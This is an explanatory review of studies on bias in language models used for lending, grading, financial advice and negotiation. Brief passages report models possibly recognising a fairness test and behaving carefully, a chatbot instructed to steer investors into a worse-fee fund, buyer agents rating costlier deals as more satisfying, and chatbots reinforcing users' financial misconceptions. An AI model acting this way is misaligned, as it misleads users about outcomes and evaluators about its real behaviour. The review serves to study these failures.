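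The gap in approvals grew to 13.3 percentage points for applicants with low credit scores, which supports the suspicion that a sample of refused applications exaggerates the average gap. Weaker clues to race produced much smaller gaps. When a distinctively Black or white name replaced the stated race, the gap was 1.3 percentage points in approvals and 0.10 points in interest rates. Listing a city with many Black residents raised the interest rate by 0.06 points and had no clear effect on approvals.

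Unlike Agarwal and colleagues, Bowen and colleagues found that a simple instruction reduced bias. Adding "You should use no bias in making this decision" eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap from 0.35 to 0.14 points. GPT-4 Turbo is probably better at following instructions than the small models, but its task was also easier because it could ignore the line stating the applicant's race.

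More recent models show no clear penalty for Black names. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on hiring, lending and medical triage. For lending, it combined each of twelve credit files with 40 names. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models scored the files 0.045 points higher with Black names than with white ones, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

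The models might have recognised the test and behaved carefully. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked them in an open question what a single-file request was for, none described it as a fairness test, but many chose that answer in a multiple-choice question. Names were also the only clue to race, which is a more definite limit. A model could ignore a name and still react to a neighbourhood, and no one seems to have repeated the neighbourhood test on these larger models.

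The credit files came from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), which also describes a statistical error in some audits. These audits compare the gap between the best- and worst-treated of six groups with the difference between two repeated runs. By chance alone, the highest and lowest of six numbers are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two numbers are, so such an audit would report a disparity even if the model treated every group alike.

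### From a bare prompt to a full file

A study of racial disparity also helps show whether results from short prompts hold for realistic loan applications. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) asked five open models to set interest rates for 197 simulated mortgage applicants. One prompt gave only the applicant's race and credit score, much like a laboratory task. The other added details including income, loan amount and debt. The table shows how much more the models charged Black applicants, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

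| Extra interest for Black applicants | Credit score only | Fuller file |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 5 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 32 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 |

Only the direction of the gap was fairly consistent between the two prompts. It was the same in four of the five models, but Command R favoured Black applicants in the short prompt and penalised them in the longer one. The size of the gap changed too much for the short prompt to give a useful estimate. The models' ranking also changed. Llama 3.1 8B charged Black applicants the largest premium in the short prompt and the smallest in the longer one, so a lender choosing a model with the short prompt would have rejected the one with the smallest gap on fuller files. Five models from 2024 are too few to support a general rule.

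The fuller file also reduced the influence of an irrelevant detail, the loan officer's race. Cook and Kazinnik told Mistral that it was a white, Black or Latino loan officer. With only the credit score to go on, the "white" officer charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white applicants, and the "Black" officer charged them 37 less. With the fuller file, the "white" officer charged them 14 more and the "Black" officer 7 more. Changing the officer from white to Black therefore moved the gap by 7 basis points, down from 68. If the same is true of irrelevant numbers, anchoring should also be weaker in a full loan file than in a bare question, but this experiment didn't test that.

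When the fuller file named a university instead of the applicant's race, all five models charged graduates of Howard, a historically Black university, more than graduates of Brigham Young, by an average of between 1 and 16 basis points. When the file gave only the credit score and the university, Command R charged Howard graduates less. Religion may explain part of the difference as well as race, because nearly all of Brigham Young's students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints.

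### Missing tests of anchoring and framing

These audits measure how a decision changes with the applicant's apparent group, so they don't show anchoring or framing. Tests for those cognitive biases could instead vary the amount an applicant requests, an earlier reviewer's score, the default option, or the order of the files. Only file order seems to have a published test that includes lending. Vohra and Ravikiran asked their five models to rank four applications at a time, and balanced the lists so that strong and weak applications appeared equally often in each position. The application listed first gained 0.11 places on average, equivalent to moving up one place in about one list in nine.

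That figure combines lending with hiring and triage, so the effect in lending alone could be larger or smaller. It would matter most to a lender that ranks applicants for a limited number of loans. Assessing each application in a separate prompt would avoid the problem.

### Scoring work that already has a score

A loan file often includes someone else's assessment, just as work graded in several rounds often comes with an earlier score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight models graded 20 pieces of writing and code from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the work as a revision and gave an earlier score. A program had picked that score at random from below the pass mark, so the score was unrelated to the quality of the work.

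Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they saw an earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average grade fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. In lending, the equivalent would be a weak internal rating that stays on an applicant's file and makes refusal more likely at each new review.

An anchoring index can miss the effect of simply showing a model an earlier score. When GPT-4.1 graded one summary, its grade rose by 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score, an index of 0.27. Kapetanovic and colleagues then added a warning to disregard earlier scores, and the index fell to about zero, meaning that the size of the earlier score had almost no effect. Yet the grades were still 0.46 points lower than when the model received the same warning but saw no earlier score. A lender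 that compared only high and low earlier ratings would conclude that the warning had worked, so its test also needs files with no earlier rating.

The earlier score may not account for the whole drop, because the prompt also gave the attempt number, and a reader might expect a third attempt to be weaker. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a prompt that called the work a revision without giving a score. It generally lowered grades less, but it left out the attempt number too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number.

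The effect also appeared in decisions between categories, which are closer to approving or refusing a loan. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 marketing messages that people had sorted into three classes by whether they followed the rules. An older model had misclassified 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of those errors when it judged the messages without the wrong label, but only 11.3% when the label was included. When the researchers deliberately attached wrong labels to the other 219 messages, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%.

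These results exaggerate the harm that earlier labels would do in normal use, because every label in the test was wrong. The older model was right on about half of all the messages, and so was GPT-4.1 working alone, according to the accuracy figures for the two groups. An earlier label would be about as reliable as GPT-4.1's own judgement, so it would be sensible to give it some weight. The experiment shows that GPT-4.1's judgements aren't independent of earlier labels, but not that relying on those labels makes its judgements worse overall.

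### Admissions files in sequence and reworded risks

In university admissions, as in lending, an officer reads a file and then accepts or rejects the applicant. *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses 13,465 prompts to test models for cognitive biases in such decisions. Its anchoring test presents student profiles in different orders to see whether a model's decisions stay the same.

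He and Liu (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, adapted these files into a more controlled test. They showed a model one student's file with a decision to admit or reject, then asked it to decide on the next student. The earlier decision changed the acceptance rate by about 11 percentage points for GPT-4o and 24 for Llama 3 70B, in opposite directions, and by less than 1 point for GPT-4o mini. One of the two larger effects must therefore run in the same direction as the human loan officers' error, in which one approval made the next less likely. Because the direction depends on the model, a lender can't correct for this bias without testing the model it uses.

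The same study compared "Would you admit the student?" with "Would you reject the student?". The wording changed admission rates by at most about 6 percentage points in each of the four models. This is mildly reassuring, since other models leaned towards answering "no" in moral dilemmas, but all four models date from 2024.

Describing a risk differently had a larger effect in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026). The study used 240 scenarios, a quarter of them about finance, in which someone was considering an important step such as an investment. One version might give a 60% chance of success, and the other a 40% chance of not succeeding. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain, and the answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a check on three of the models, answers varied much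 less when the same prompt was repeated.

Answers switched directly between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases. Far more often, the negative wording turned "uncertain" into "no" or "yes" into "uncertain". If a lender approves on "yes", refuses on "no" and sends uncertain cases to a person, then under the negative wording it would refuse some applicants who would otherwise get a human review, and send some to review who would otherwise get the loan straight away.

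The effect may be smaller in ordinary lending. The negative wording raised the models' risk ratings by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was 20%, but by only 0.11 points when it was 80%. Most borrowers repay, so a lender would usually compare about a 95% chance of repayment with a 5% chance of default, which is outside the range that Zhang and colleagues tested. They also asked the models whether a person should take a risk, which differs from a lender's decision about whether to accept a borrower's risk.

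### A random recommendation and a $2,000 difference

A lender could test its own model for anchoring fairly easily. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model sets credit-card limits and its files include an earlier reviewer's recommendation. For each file, the lender tosses a coin to decide whether that recommendation will be $5,000 or $15,000, and changes nothing else. If the anchoring index is 0.2, the average difference in the model's limits is

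0.2 × ($15,000 − $5,000) = $2,000

so an applicant who would receive $8,000 after the low recommendation would receive $10,000 after the high one.

The coin toss matters because real recommendations depend on applicants' finances. Reviewers recommend higher limits for applicants with higher incomes and fewer debts, and a model would give those applicants higher limits even without seeing the recommendation. In the lender's past files, the average limit might be $6,000 after a recommendation of $5,000 and $14,000 after one of $15,000. The index would then appear to be 0.8, although most of the difference came from the applicants' finances. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of applicants, so only the recommendation can explain a difference in their average limits.

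Random assignment shows how far the recommendation moves the limit, but not whether the model is wrong to follow it. The model doesn't know about the coin toss, and a real reviewer's opinion would deserve some weight. If the model's own estimate and the reviewer's are both right on average, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination gives the reviewer's figure a weight of

m² ÷ (m² + r²)

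where m is the typical size of the model's error and r that of the reviewer's. If the reviewer's errors are typically twice as large, the weight is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. An index of 0.2 would then be exactly right.

The lender can separate sensible trust in the figure from bias by repeating the test with the figure labelled as random, as *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* does for general estimates. A random figure should have no effect on the limits, so if they still differ by $2,000, all of that difference is bias.

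### Legal duties on decisions and reasons

American law addresses group disparity much more directly than cognitive bias. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics, but it doesn't stop a lender from relying too heavily on a number it saw earlier if it does so equally for all applicants.

Regulation B, which implements the act, also covers the statement of reasons a lender gives for refusing credit. Agarwal and colleagues explain that the statement must be specific and give the principal reasons, and that citing the lender's internal standards isn't enough. They think an unexplained "Other" comes close to breaking this rule. They also point out that regulators wrote the rule for reasons that lenders compose themselves, so it is unclear how it applies to reasons written by a model.

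European Union law focuses more on automation. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. It doesn't cover mortgages, and it set November 20, 2026 as the date for member states to start applying its rules. The AI Act of 2024 classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

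Anchoring could make the stated reason for a refusal misleading, even if it looked specific. If a model refused a mortgage because an earlier reviewer's low figure pulled its estimate down, none of the nine standard reasons except "Other" would describe this, so the model would probably cite the debt ratio or the collateral. The applicant might then spend a year paying off debt and apply again with the same low figure still in the file.

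## Do these biases appear when models give financial advice?

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about half of American and British adults reported using language models for financial guidance. Experiments have found that models often rely on a few facts about the client and on familiar rules of thumb, but few of these experiments test anchoring or framing directly. Errors are also harder to identify in financial advice than in lending. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repays, but good investment advice can still lose money, and what counts as an error depends on the client's goals and attitude to risk.

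### Three explanations for the same advice

Suppose a 35-year-old asks a model how to invest $60,000, and it recommends putting 30% in a stock fund and the rest in a savings account. If this doesn't suit her, there are at least three possible explanations. The model may have a bias of its own, such as giving losses too much weight. It may be repeating a rule of thumb, such as recommending a standard low-risk portfolio to anyone who sounds cautious. Or it may have gone along with a mistake in her question, such as a claim that stocks always crash after three good years.

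An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing one part of the prompt at a time:

| Explanation | What to change | Sign that the explanation holds |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own bias | something irrelevant, such as the order of the options | the advice changes |
| A rule of thumb | a fact that matters, such as when she needs the money | the advice barely changes, or jumps between round numbers |
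| The client's bias | her mistaken remark, compared with a neutral one | the advice moves towards her mistake |

A rule of thumb isn't necessarily a bias. For example, keeping a few months' expenses in cash is sensible for most households. The third test also needs care, because a client who expects a crash may really dislike losses, and her adviser should respect that. The experimenter therefore has to state the client's attitude to risk separately and keep it the same in both versions.

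In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, a 2026 working paper, models chose between a safe and a risky asset after seeing images unrelated to the payoffs. Positive images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points. The models' estimates of the probability that the risky asset was good hardly changed and stayed close to Bayes' rule, so checking only their forecasts would have missed the bias. Clients rarely attach cheerful pictures to questions about retirement, but fund brochures contain many of them. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) reviews other research in which models' choices between two investments depended on which came first.

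### Which facts about the client affect the advice

The second test needs many clients who differ in known ways. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings and other characteristics varied almost independently. GPT-4o and three models from the GPT-5.4 family built a portfolio for each client from the same 20 products. Ross and Lo then fitted simple statistical models to predict the portfolios from the clients' characteristics, and calculated each characteristic's share of the predictive weight.

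They summarised the weights in a concentration score. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the characteristics' shares of the total weight, the score is

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + …

The score equals 1 when a single characteristic has all the weight. If one characteristic had 88% of the weight and twelve others had 1% each, the score would be 0.88² + 12 × 0.01², or about 0.78. GPT-4o had that score for the amount it put in stocks.

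In most models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried between 57% and 88% of the weight. Age and investment timeline mattered less, and income hardly mattered. These models recommended stocks to clients who called themselves aggressive and bonds to those who called themselves conservative. The largest model, GPT-5.4, weighted the factors more evenly.

With this method, Ross and Lo don't have to decide which portfolio is right for each client, because they argue only that the choice shouldn't depend almost entirely on one characteristic. But risk tolerance deserves a large weight, since a client who can't bear losses shouldn't hold many stocks, whatever their income. The weights are also relative, and depend partly on how widely each characteristic varied among the invented clients. The study therefore shows that the advice relied heavily on one characteristic, but not how far any portfolio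 was from a suitable one.

When the models had to search the web before answering, they spread their recommendations over more kinds of assets. The GPT-5.4 models also gave different clients more similar portfolios when they searched, possibly because the searches kept returning the same popular products. Searching cut GPT-4o's concentration score for cash by 65% but raised its score for stocks by 16%.

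Newer models also rely heavily on risk tolerance, but not on that alone. In *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each advised the same 1,000 invented clients five times, recommending a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks. All three relied mainly on risk tolerance and time horizon, both of which should matter. However, some models generally recommended more risk than others, so a client's portfolio depended partly on which model advised her. There were also small differences between demographic groups. Only Claude's advice varied with gender, and Gemini recommended slightly safer portfolios for non-white clients.

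In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues made a wider comparison of 32 models and 64 investor profiles, and found that models could generally produce suitable advice that took important client characteristics into account. This is compatible with Ross and Lo's results, because a portfolio that mostly follows risk tolerance will suit many clients reasonably well. It will be least suitable for clients whose other circumstances conflict with their risk tolerance, such as a risk-tolerant investor who needs the money next year.

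Human advisers are an imperfect standard. Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* that professionals responded to investors' characteristics more than lay people did, broadly as portfolio theory recommends. But the professionals' own income and risk aversion also affected their advice.

### A lifetime of following the advice

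Real clients don't write tidy profiles, so Choukhmane and colleagues asked about 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and request advice in their own words. Because small errors in advice can accumulate over decades, the researchers then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. Each year, a program picked a request written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, inserted the simulated person's figures and sent it to GPT-5.2. A second model turned the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. Random changes in pay, employment and investment returns then determined the person's finances for the following year.

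The researchers compared the results with life-cycle theory, which describes how people should save and invest to keep their spending fairly steady as their income changes. The advice would bring most people closer to the theory on the broad points. A third of the survey respondents owned no stocks, and the average respondent had about 30% of their wealth in stocks. Nearly all the simulated people who followed the advice owned stocks, which made up about 65% of their wealth on average and were mostly in diversified funds. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000, while almost every simulated person had more than that by age 30. The simulated figures assume that people follow the model's advice exactly, but the study didn't test whether they would.

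The details of the advice looked more like rules of thumb. Of the recommended saving rates, 31% were multiples of 10%. In retirement, over 98% of withdrawals were at or below 4% of assets, in line with a well-known rule for making savings last. Under life-cycle theory, almost nobody would withdraw so little.

Choukhmane and colleagues expressed this thrift as a discount factor, β, which measures how much people value the future. Spending t years from now counts βᵗ times as much as spending today, and β is normally below 1 because people would rather have things sooner. The advice implied a β of 1.034, so spending 30 years from now would count 1.034³⁰, or about 2.7, times as much as spending today. Few clients would say they value the future that much. The advice would make more sense if clients usually save less than an adviser tells them to, or want to leave money to their children.

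Some of the advice reproduced mistakes that people make. When a simulated job loss cut income by about half, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar proportion, even when the person had ample savings. Real households also cut back after losing a job, but the theory recommends drawing on savings.

The clearest human-like habit was a failure to rebalance. Suppose a client has $60 in stocks and $40 in bonds, and stocks rise by 30%. She now has $78 in stocks out of $118, so her stock share has drifted from 60% to 66%. In the theory, she would sell some stocks to return to her target. Under GPT-5.2's advice, nearly all of the drift remained, because the advice usually covered where to put new savings but not what to do with existing ones. Choukhmane and colleagues cite a study that found about half as much inertia in real households.

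To test whether the clients' requests caused these problems, the researchers replaced them with a detailed prompt that listed the person's full finances and asked for professional life-cycle advice. Round numbers became less common, spending fell less after a job loss, and β fell to 0.99. The failure to rebalance remained, so neither missing information nor informal wording explains it. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra showed the same main patterns when given the clients' own requests.

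The same study separated the effect of a client's stated gender from the effect of what the client wrote. The researchers took requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". Women's requests labeled female led to stock allocations 1.50 percentage points lower than men's requests labeled male. Differences in what women and men wrote accounted for 0.96 points, and the label for the other 0.54. The label's effect is a group disparity. The effect of the writing could come from the model responding to real preferences or accommodating a bias, and the experiment can't distinguish the two. Racial labels had essentially no effect.

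These effects are small compared with the model's inconsistency. When the researchers sent the same request five times, the recommended stock allocation typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Repeating the question could therefore change a single client's recommendation more than changing the gender label. But the label's effect is always in the same direction, so it doesn't average out.

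### Safety training and cautious portfolios

Some of the caution models show may come from their safety training. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) further trained a version of Mistral 7B on 180 examples of harmless, helpful and honest behaviour. They then asked how much of $10 it would put into an asset with an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it all. In a more realistic task, they gave it past returns and asked it to divide money between American stocks and government bonds.

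| Average amount put at risk | Original model | After training on all three qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble, out of $10 | $6.98 | $1.82 |
| Stocks, given returns outside recessions | 54% | 35% |
| Stocks, given returns in recessions | 43% | 4% |

The trained model still invested less than the original when the prompt told both to love risk. But the gamble is a poor test of excessive caution, because each dollar invested is equally likely to gain or lose a dollar. The average gain is zero, so anyone who dislikes risk should invest nothing. By that standard, the original model's $6.98 is harder to defend than the trained model's $1.82. Stocks also tend to do badly in recessions, so holding few may have been a sensible response to those figures. The fall from 54% to 35% outside recessions is better evidence that training made the model more cautious.

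A later version of the study, *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), covered 50 models and used a more favorable gamble, with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it. The average gain is about 15 cents per dollar staked, so a model that refuses now gives up money on average. The researchers retrained five major models, including GPT-4o, and estimated that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. They treat this caution as a preference rather than a bias.

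Models often give more cautious advice than professionals, but not always. Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), in *Financial advice behavior*, asked 190 private-bank advisers to choose one of seven portfolios, from safest to riskiest, for each of ten fictional wealthy clients. The advisers' average choice was 3.68. When the prompt included no personal details about an adviser, ChatGPT's average was 0.19 lower and Gemini's was 1.15 lower. The models also varied their choices less from client to client, which can leave clients who want growth with too little risk even when the average looks reasonable.

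The published version of that study covered nine models. According to King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most were more cautious than the professionals, but some newer ones recommended more risk, and one configuration of GPT-5.2 closely matched the human choices overall. Safety training evidently doesn't make every model cautious. Under the most cautious configuration, £100,000 would grow to about £189,100 in 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation. A typical 1% annual fee would reduce the human figure to about £190,300, so paying for human advice could cancel almost all of its advantage.

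The professionals aren't a neutral benchmark. In Baeckström and Matkovskyy's data, advisers who held more stocks also had real clients with more stocks, and advisers who took more risk were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios to the fictional clients. The advisers also answered in late 2019 and early 2020, years before the models did.

Models can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate a client's tolerance for risk. *Evaluating AI for Finance* (Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues, 2025) had eight models rate clients' risk tolerance on a scale from −14 to 28. For clients with a low tolerance, the models' average ratings ranged from 2 to nearly 8, against a benchmark of −5. For clients with a high tolerance, the averages were within about a point of the benchmark. A model that acted on these ratings would expose its most cautious clients to too much risk. However, the researchers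 designed the points formula behind the benchmark, and another reasonable formula could give different errors.

Whether a particular cautious recommendation is wrong depends on the client. Return to the 35-year-old with $60,000, and suppose that savings pay 3% a year while the stock fund has an even chance of gaining 25% or losing 15%. If she puts a fraction s in the fund, a bad year leaves her with

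60,000 × (1.03 − 0.18s) = 61,800 − 10,800s

If she needs $58,000 for a house in a year, s can't exceed about 35%, so the model's 30% is good advice. At 50%, a bad year would leave her $1,600 short.

Now suppose the money is for retirement in 30 years, and she has other savings for emergencies. If her choices between gambles fit logarithmic utility, the best fraction is the one that maximises

½ ln(1.03 + 0.22s) + ½ ln(1.03 − 0.18s)

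which is 52%. A more cautious client, whose utility is −1 divided by her wealth, should choose about 26%.

| The client | Suitable fraction in stocks | A recommendation of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Needs $58,000 in a year | at most 35% | right |
| Saving for retirement, very cautious | 26% | about right |
| Saving for retirement, moderately cautious | 52% | too cautious |

Rebalancing to 30% every year instead of 52% would cost the third client about $23,500 on average over the 30 years. As with the teachers' pension fund, the right percentage depends on what the money is for, so a single recommendation of 30% can't show that a model is biased. Recommending 30% to all three clients would show that the model ignores relevant facts. If it recommended too low a percentage to most clients whose preferences are known, that would be a bias towards caution.

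### Clients who bring their own biases

A client's mistaken remarks could lead a model into the same mistake. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested this with eight models released in 2024 and early 2025 and nine biases, including anchoring, framing and loss aversion. The decisions came from a general benchmark rather than financial advice. Each model answered with no earlier message from a user, after a neutral message, and after a message that displayed one of the nine biases. The study used 24,300 combinations of scenario and biased message.

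The bias score compares a model's numerical answers to a neutral and a bias-inducing version of the same scenario. At 0 the model shows no bias, and at 1 it shows the most the measure allows. Four of the models illustrate the range of results:

| Average bias score | No message | Neutral message | Biased message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 |
| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 |
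| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 |

In six of the eight models, the score was higher after a biased message than with no message. A neutral message raised the score in seven models, and in most of those the score was lower after a biased message than after a neutral one. Without the neutral condition, researchers would have attributed the increase to the user's bias. The models also didn't tend to copy the specific bias they had read. For example, their anchoring hardly changed whatever the message contained, including when the user had anchored.

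Weerasekara and colleagues calculated the score by averaging the size of each effect and ignoring its direction, so a model would score as more biased even if its answers had only become more erratic. Some of the increase after a neutral message could therefore be noise.

Models' accuracy on financial tasks seems to depend on the form of the user's remark. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) tested models as agents on such tasks. Accuracy fell only slightly or modestly when a user contradicted the right answer, but most models failed when the prompt contained information about the user's preferences that conflicted with the right answer. This is a problem for an adviser, because a client's preferences should affect her portfolio but not the model's reading of a company's accounts.

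Models can also correct clients' mistakes. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) reports three experiments in which people discussed their financial misconceptions with a chatbot. Participants rated their agreement with each misconception from −100 to 100. In the first experiment, agreement with their most strongly held misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with a neutral opinion they also discussed. The change was still present ten days later. Most people moved towards uncertainty rather than rejecting the misconception.

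The second experiment shows that this depends on the chatbot's instructions. When the prompt told it to correct the misconception, agreement fell by 49 points more than among people who did an unrelated task. When the prompt told it only to discuss the misconception, the average hardly changed, but more people became surer of their mistake:

| What participants did | Became at least 5 points surer of the misconception |
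|---|---|
| An unrelated task | 10.8% |
| Wrote down their own reasons for the belief | about 19.6% |
| Discussed it with a chatbot that had no instruction to correct it | 27.6% |

This looks like deference to the client, but the model may not have recognised the mistakes. When Ross and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o about the misconceptions directly, it agreed with several of them in some answers and disagreed with them in others. A chatbot could therefore reinforce a client's error because it defers to her or because it makes the same error itself.

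The third experiment varied the difficulty of the explanations. Explanations matched to the participant's financial knowledge reduced agreement by 54 points, about 29 points more than simpler ones did. All three experiments measured beliefs, so they don't show whether people went on to invest differently.

### Favoured products

An adviser can match a portfolio to the client and still recommend a poor product within it. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to recommend stocks, mutual funds, cryptocurrencies and savings products. They wrote 16,200 prompts that varied the client's budget, time horizon and risk tolerance, and market conditions. They measured favouritism with the Gini index, which is 0 when every recommended product receives the same amount and approaches 1 when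 a few receive nearly everything. The average was 0.94, which is what the index would be if six out of 100 products split practically all the money equally.

Apple and Microsoft were favourites across the models, and prompts designed to reduce the favouritism didn't remove it. But a high index doesn't prove bias. Companies' market values are very unequal, so an adviser who recommended every company in proportion to its market value would also score high and favour Apple and Microsoft. To show a bias, Zhi and colleagues would need to compare the recommendations with a standard such as market value, cost or expected return.

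The questions may also have enlarged the effect. Prompts about stocks asked for named companies and allowed no explanation, so the model couldn't recommend an index fund. In the more recent study by Choukhmane and colleagues, where people asked in their own words, GPT-5.2 mostly recommended diversified funds. Only 7% of its replies named a Vanguard product, and individual stocks made up a small part of the resulting portfolios.

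A company could also instruct its chatbot to favour a product. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested the effect on investors in a task with a clear right answer. Two funds followed the same index but charged different fees. For each regular investment x, the final value was

(x − purchase fee) × (1 − exit fee) × market growth

Market growth was the same for both funds, so the better choice depended only on the fees and the amount invested. In an invented example, fund A charges $1 per purchase and 10% on exit, and fund B charges $5 and 5%. Ignoring market growth, someone investing $50 at a time is left with 49 × 0.90 = $44.10 from each purchase of A and 45 × 0.95 = $42.75 from each purchase of B. At $100, B is better, leaving $90.25 compared with $89.10 for A. Choosing the worse fund is an error whatever the investor's attitude to risk.

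A chatbot built on GPT-5 mini raised the share of people who chose the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when told to promote it, and lowered that share by 29.3 points when told to promote the worse one. Human participants who earned a commission for promoting a fund also swayed investors, but less. A chatbot that claimed to come from the investor's bank outdid them by 9.9 points when promoting the better fund and 13.6 points when promoting the worse one. Telling investors that the bank had a financial interest in their choice didn't detectably weaken the chatbot's influence.

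## Do opening offers sway models in simulated negotiations?

Unlike a financial adviser, who is supposed to work for the client, the other side in a negotiation openly wants a worse price for the client, and uses its opening offer to help get one. Several research teams have had language models bargain with each other in simulations, and the agreed price usually moves with the opening offer. Showing that this is a bias is harder, because a sensible buyer can also learn something useful from an opening offer.

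### From an opening offer to an agreed price

Suppose that the seller of a house will accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $235,000. These limits are their reservation prices, and the $10,000 between them is the bargaining zone. Any price inside the zone leaves both sides better off than no deal. Each side normally knows only its own limit, so they have to feel their way towards a price. In an invented negotiation, the offers might run like this:

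| Round | Seller asks | Buyer offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $240,000 | $226,000 |
| 2 | $236,000 | $229,000 |
| 3 | $233,000 | $231,000 |
| 4 | $232,000 | accepts |

The first row holds the opening offers, and each later move towards the other side is a concession. At $232,000 the two sides gain

buyer's gain = 235,000 − 232,000 = $3,000

seller's gain = 232,000 − 225,000 = $7,000

The gains add up to $10,000 at every price in the zone, so the price only determines how the buyer and seller split that amount. A common benchmark is the Nash bargaining solution, the price at which the product of the two gains is largest. In thousands of dollars, the product is 3 × 7 = 21 at $232,000 and peaks at 5 × 5 = 25 at the midpoint, $230,000, where the gains are equal. The midpoint isn't a target for either side. For example, an agent that buys the house for $227,000 has served its user better than one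 that pays $230,000.

If the same seller had opened at $250,000 and the final price had been $234,000, the anchoring index would be 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or 0.2, little more than half the index for people in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. But the extra $2,000 is two thirds of what the buyer stood to gain, so even weak anchoring can be expensive when the bargaining zone is narrow.

### Sellers told to start high

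In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models bargain over 161 items from a data set of online classified advertisements. The seller and the buyer each had a target price, and in the main comparison the same model played both. In the first condition, the seller had no special instruction. In the second, the seller's prompt included an instruction to open above its target. The third kept that instruction and added a warning to the buyer's prompt that the seller was using this tactic. Each condition had 322 negotiations.

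The table, calculated from the study's scores, shows where the agreed price fell on average between the buyer's target (0%) and the seller's target (100%).

| Agreed price, from buyer's target (0%) to seller's (100%) | No instruction | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 70B | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 69% | 97% | 83% |

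A high opening offer shifted the price far in the seller's favour in all four models, and the warning reversed only part of that shift. Takenami and colleagues note that warnings don't remove anchoring in people either.

After each deal, both agents filled in a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure satisfaction with a negotiation. Buyers' ratings hardly fell when the seller opened high, and for GPT-4o and Llama 3 they rose slightly. In one pair of negotiations over an apartment, a GPT-4o buyer paid $2,150 after an opening of $2,550, and $2,450 after an opening of $2,750. It rated the process and its relationship with the seller more highly when it paid $300 more. Takenami and colleagues suggest that a large discount from a high opening looks like success, and the same mismatch between money and satisfaction occurs in people. A user who asked such an agent how the negotiation went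 would get a misleadingly positive answer.

The apartment example also shows a weakness in the design. The opening offer rose by $200 and the agreed price by $300, which gives an anchoring index of 1.5. If the opening offer only pulled the price towards itself, the index should be at most 1. The instruction may therefore have changed how the seller bargained afterwards as well as its first offer, in which case some of the effect in the table comes from the seller bargaining harder.

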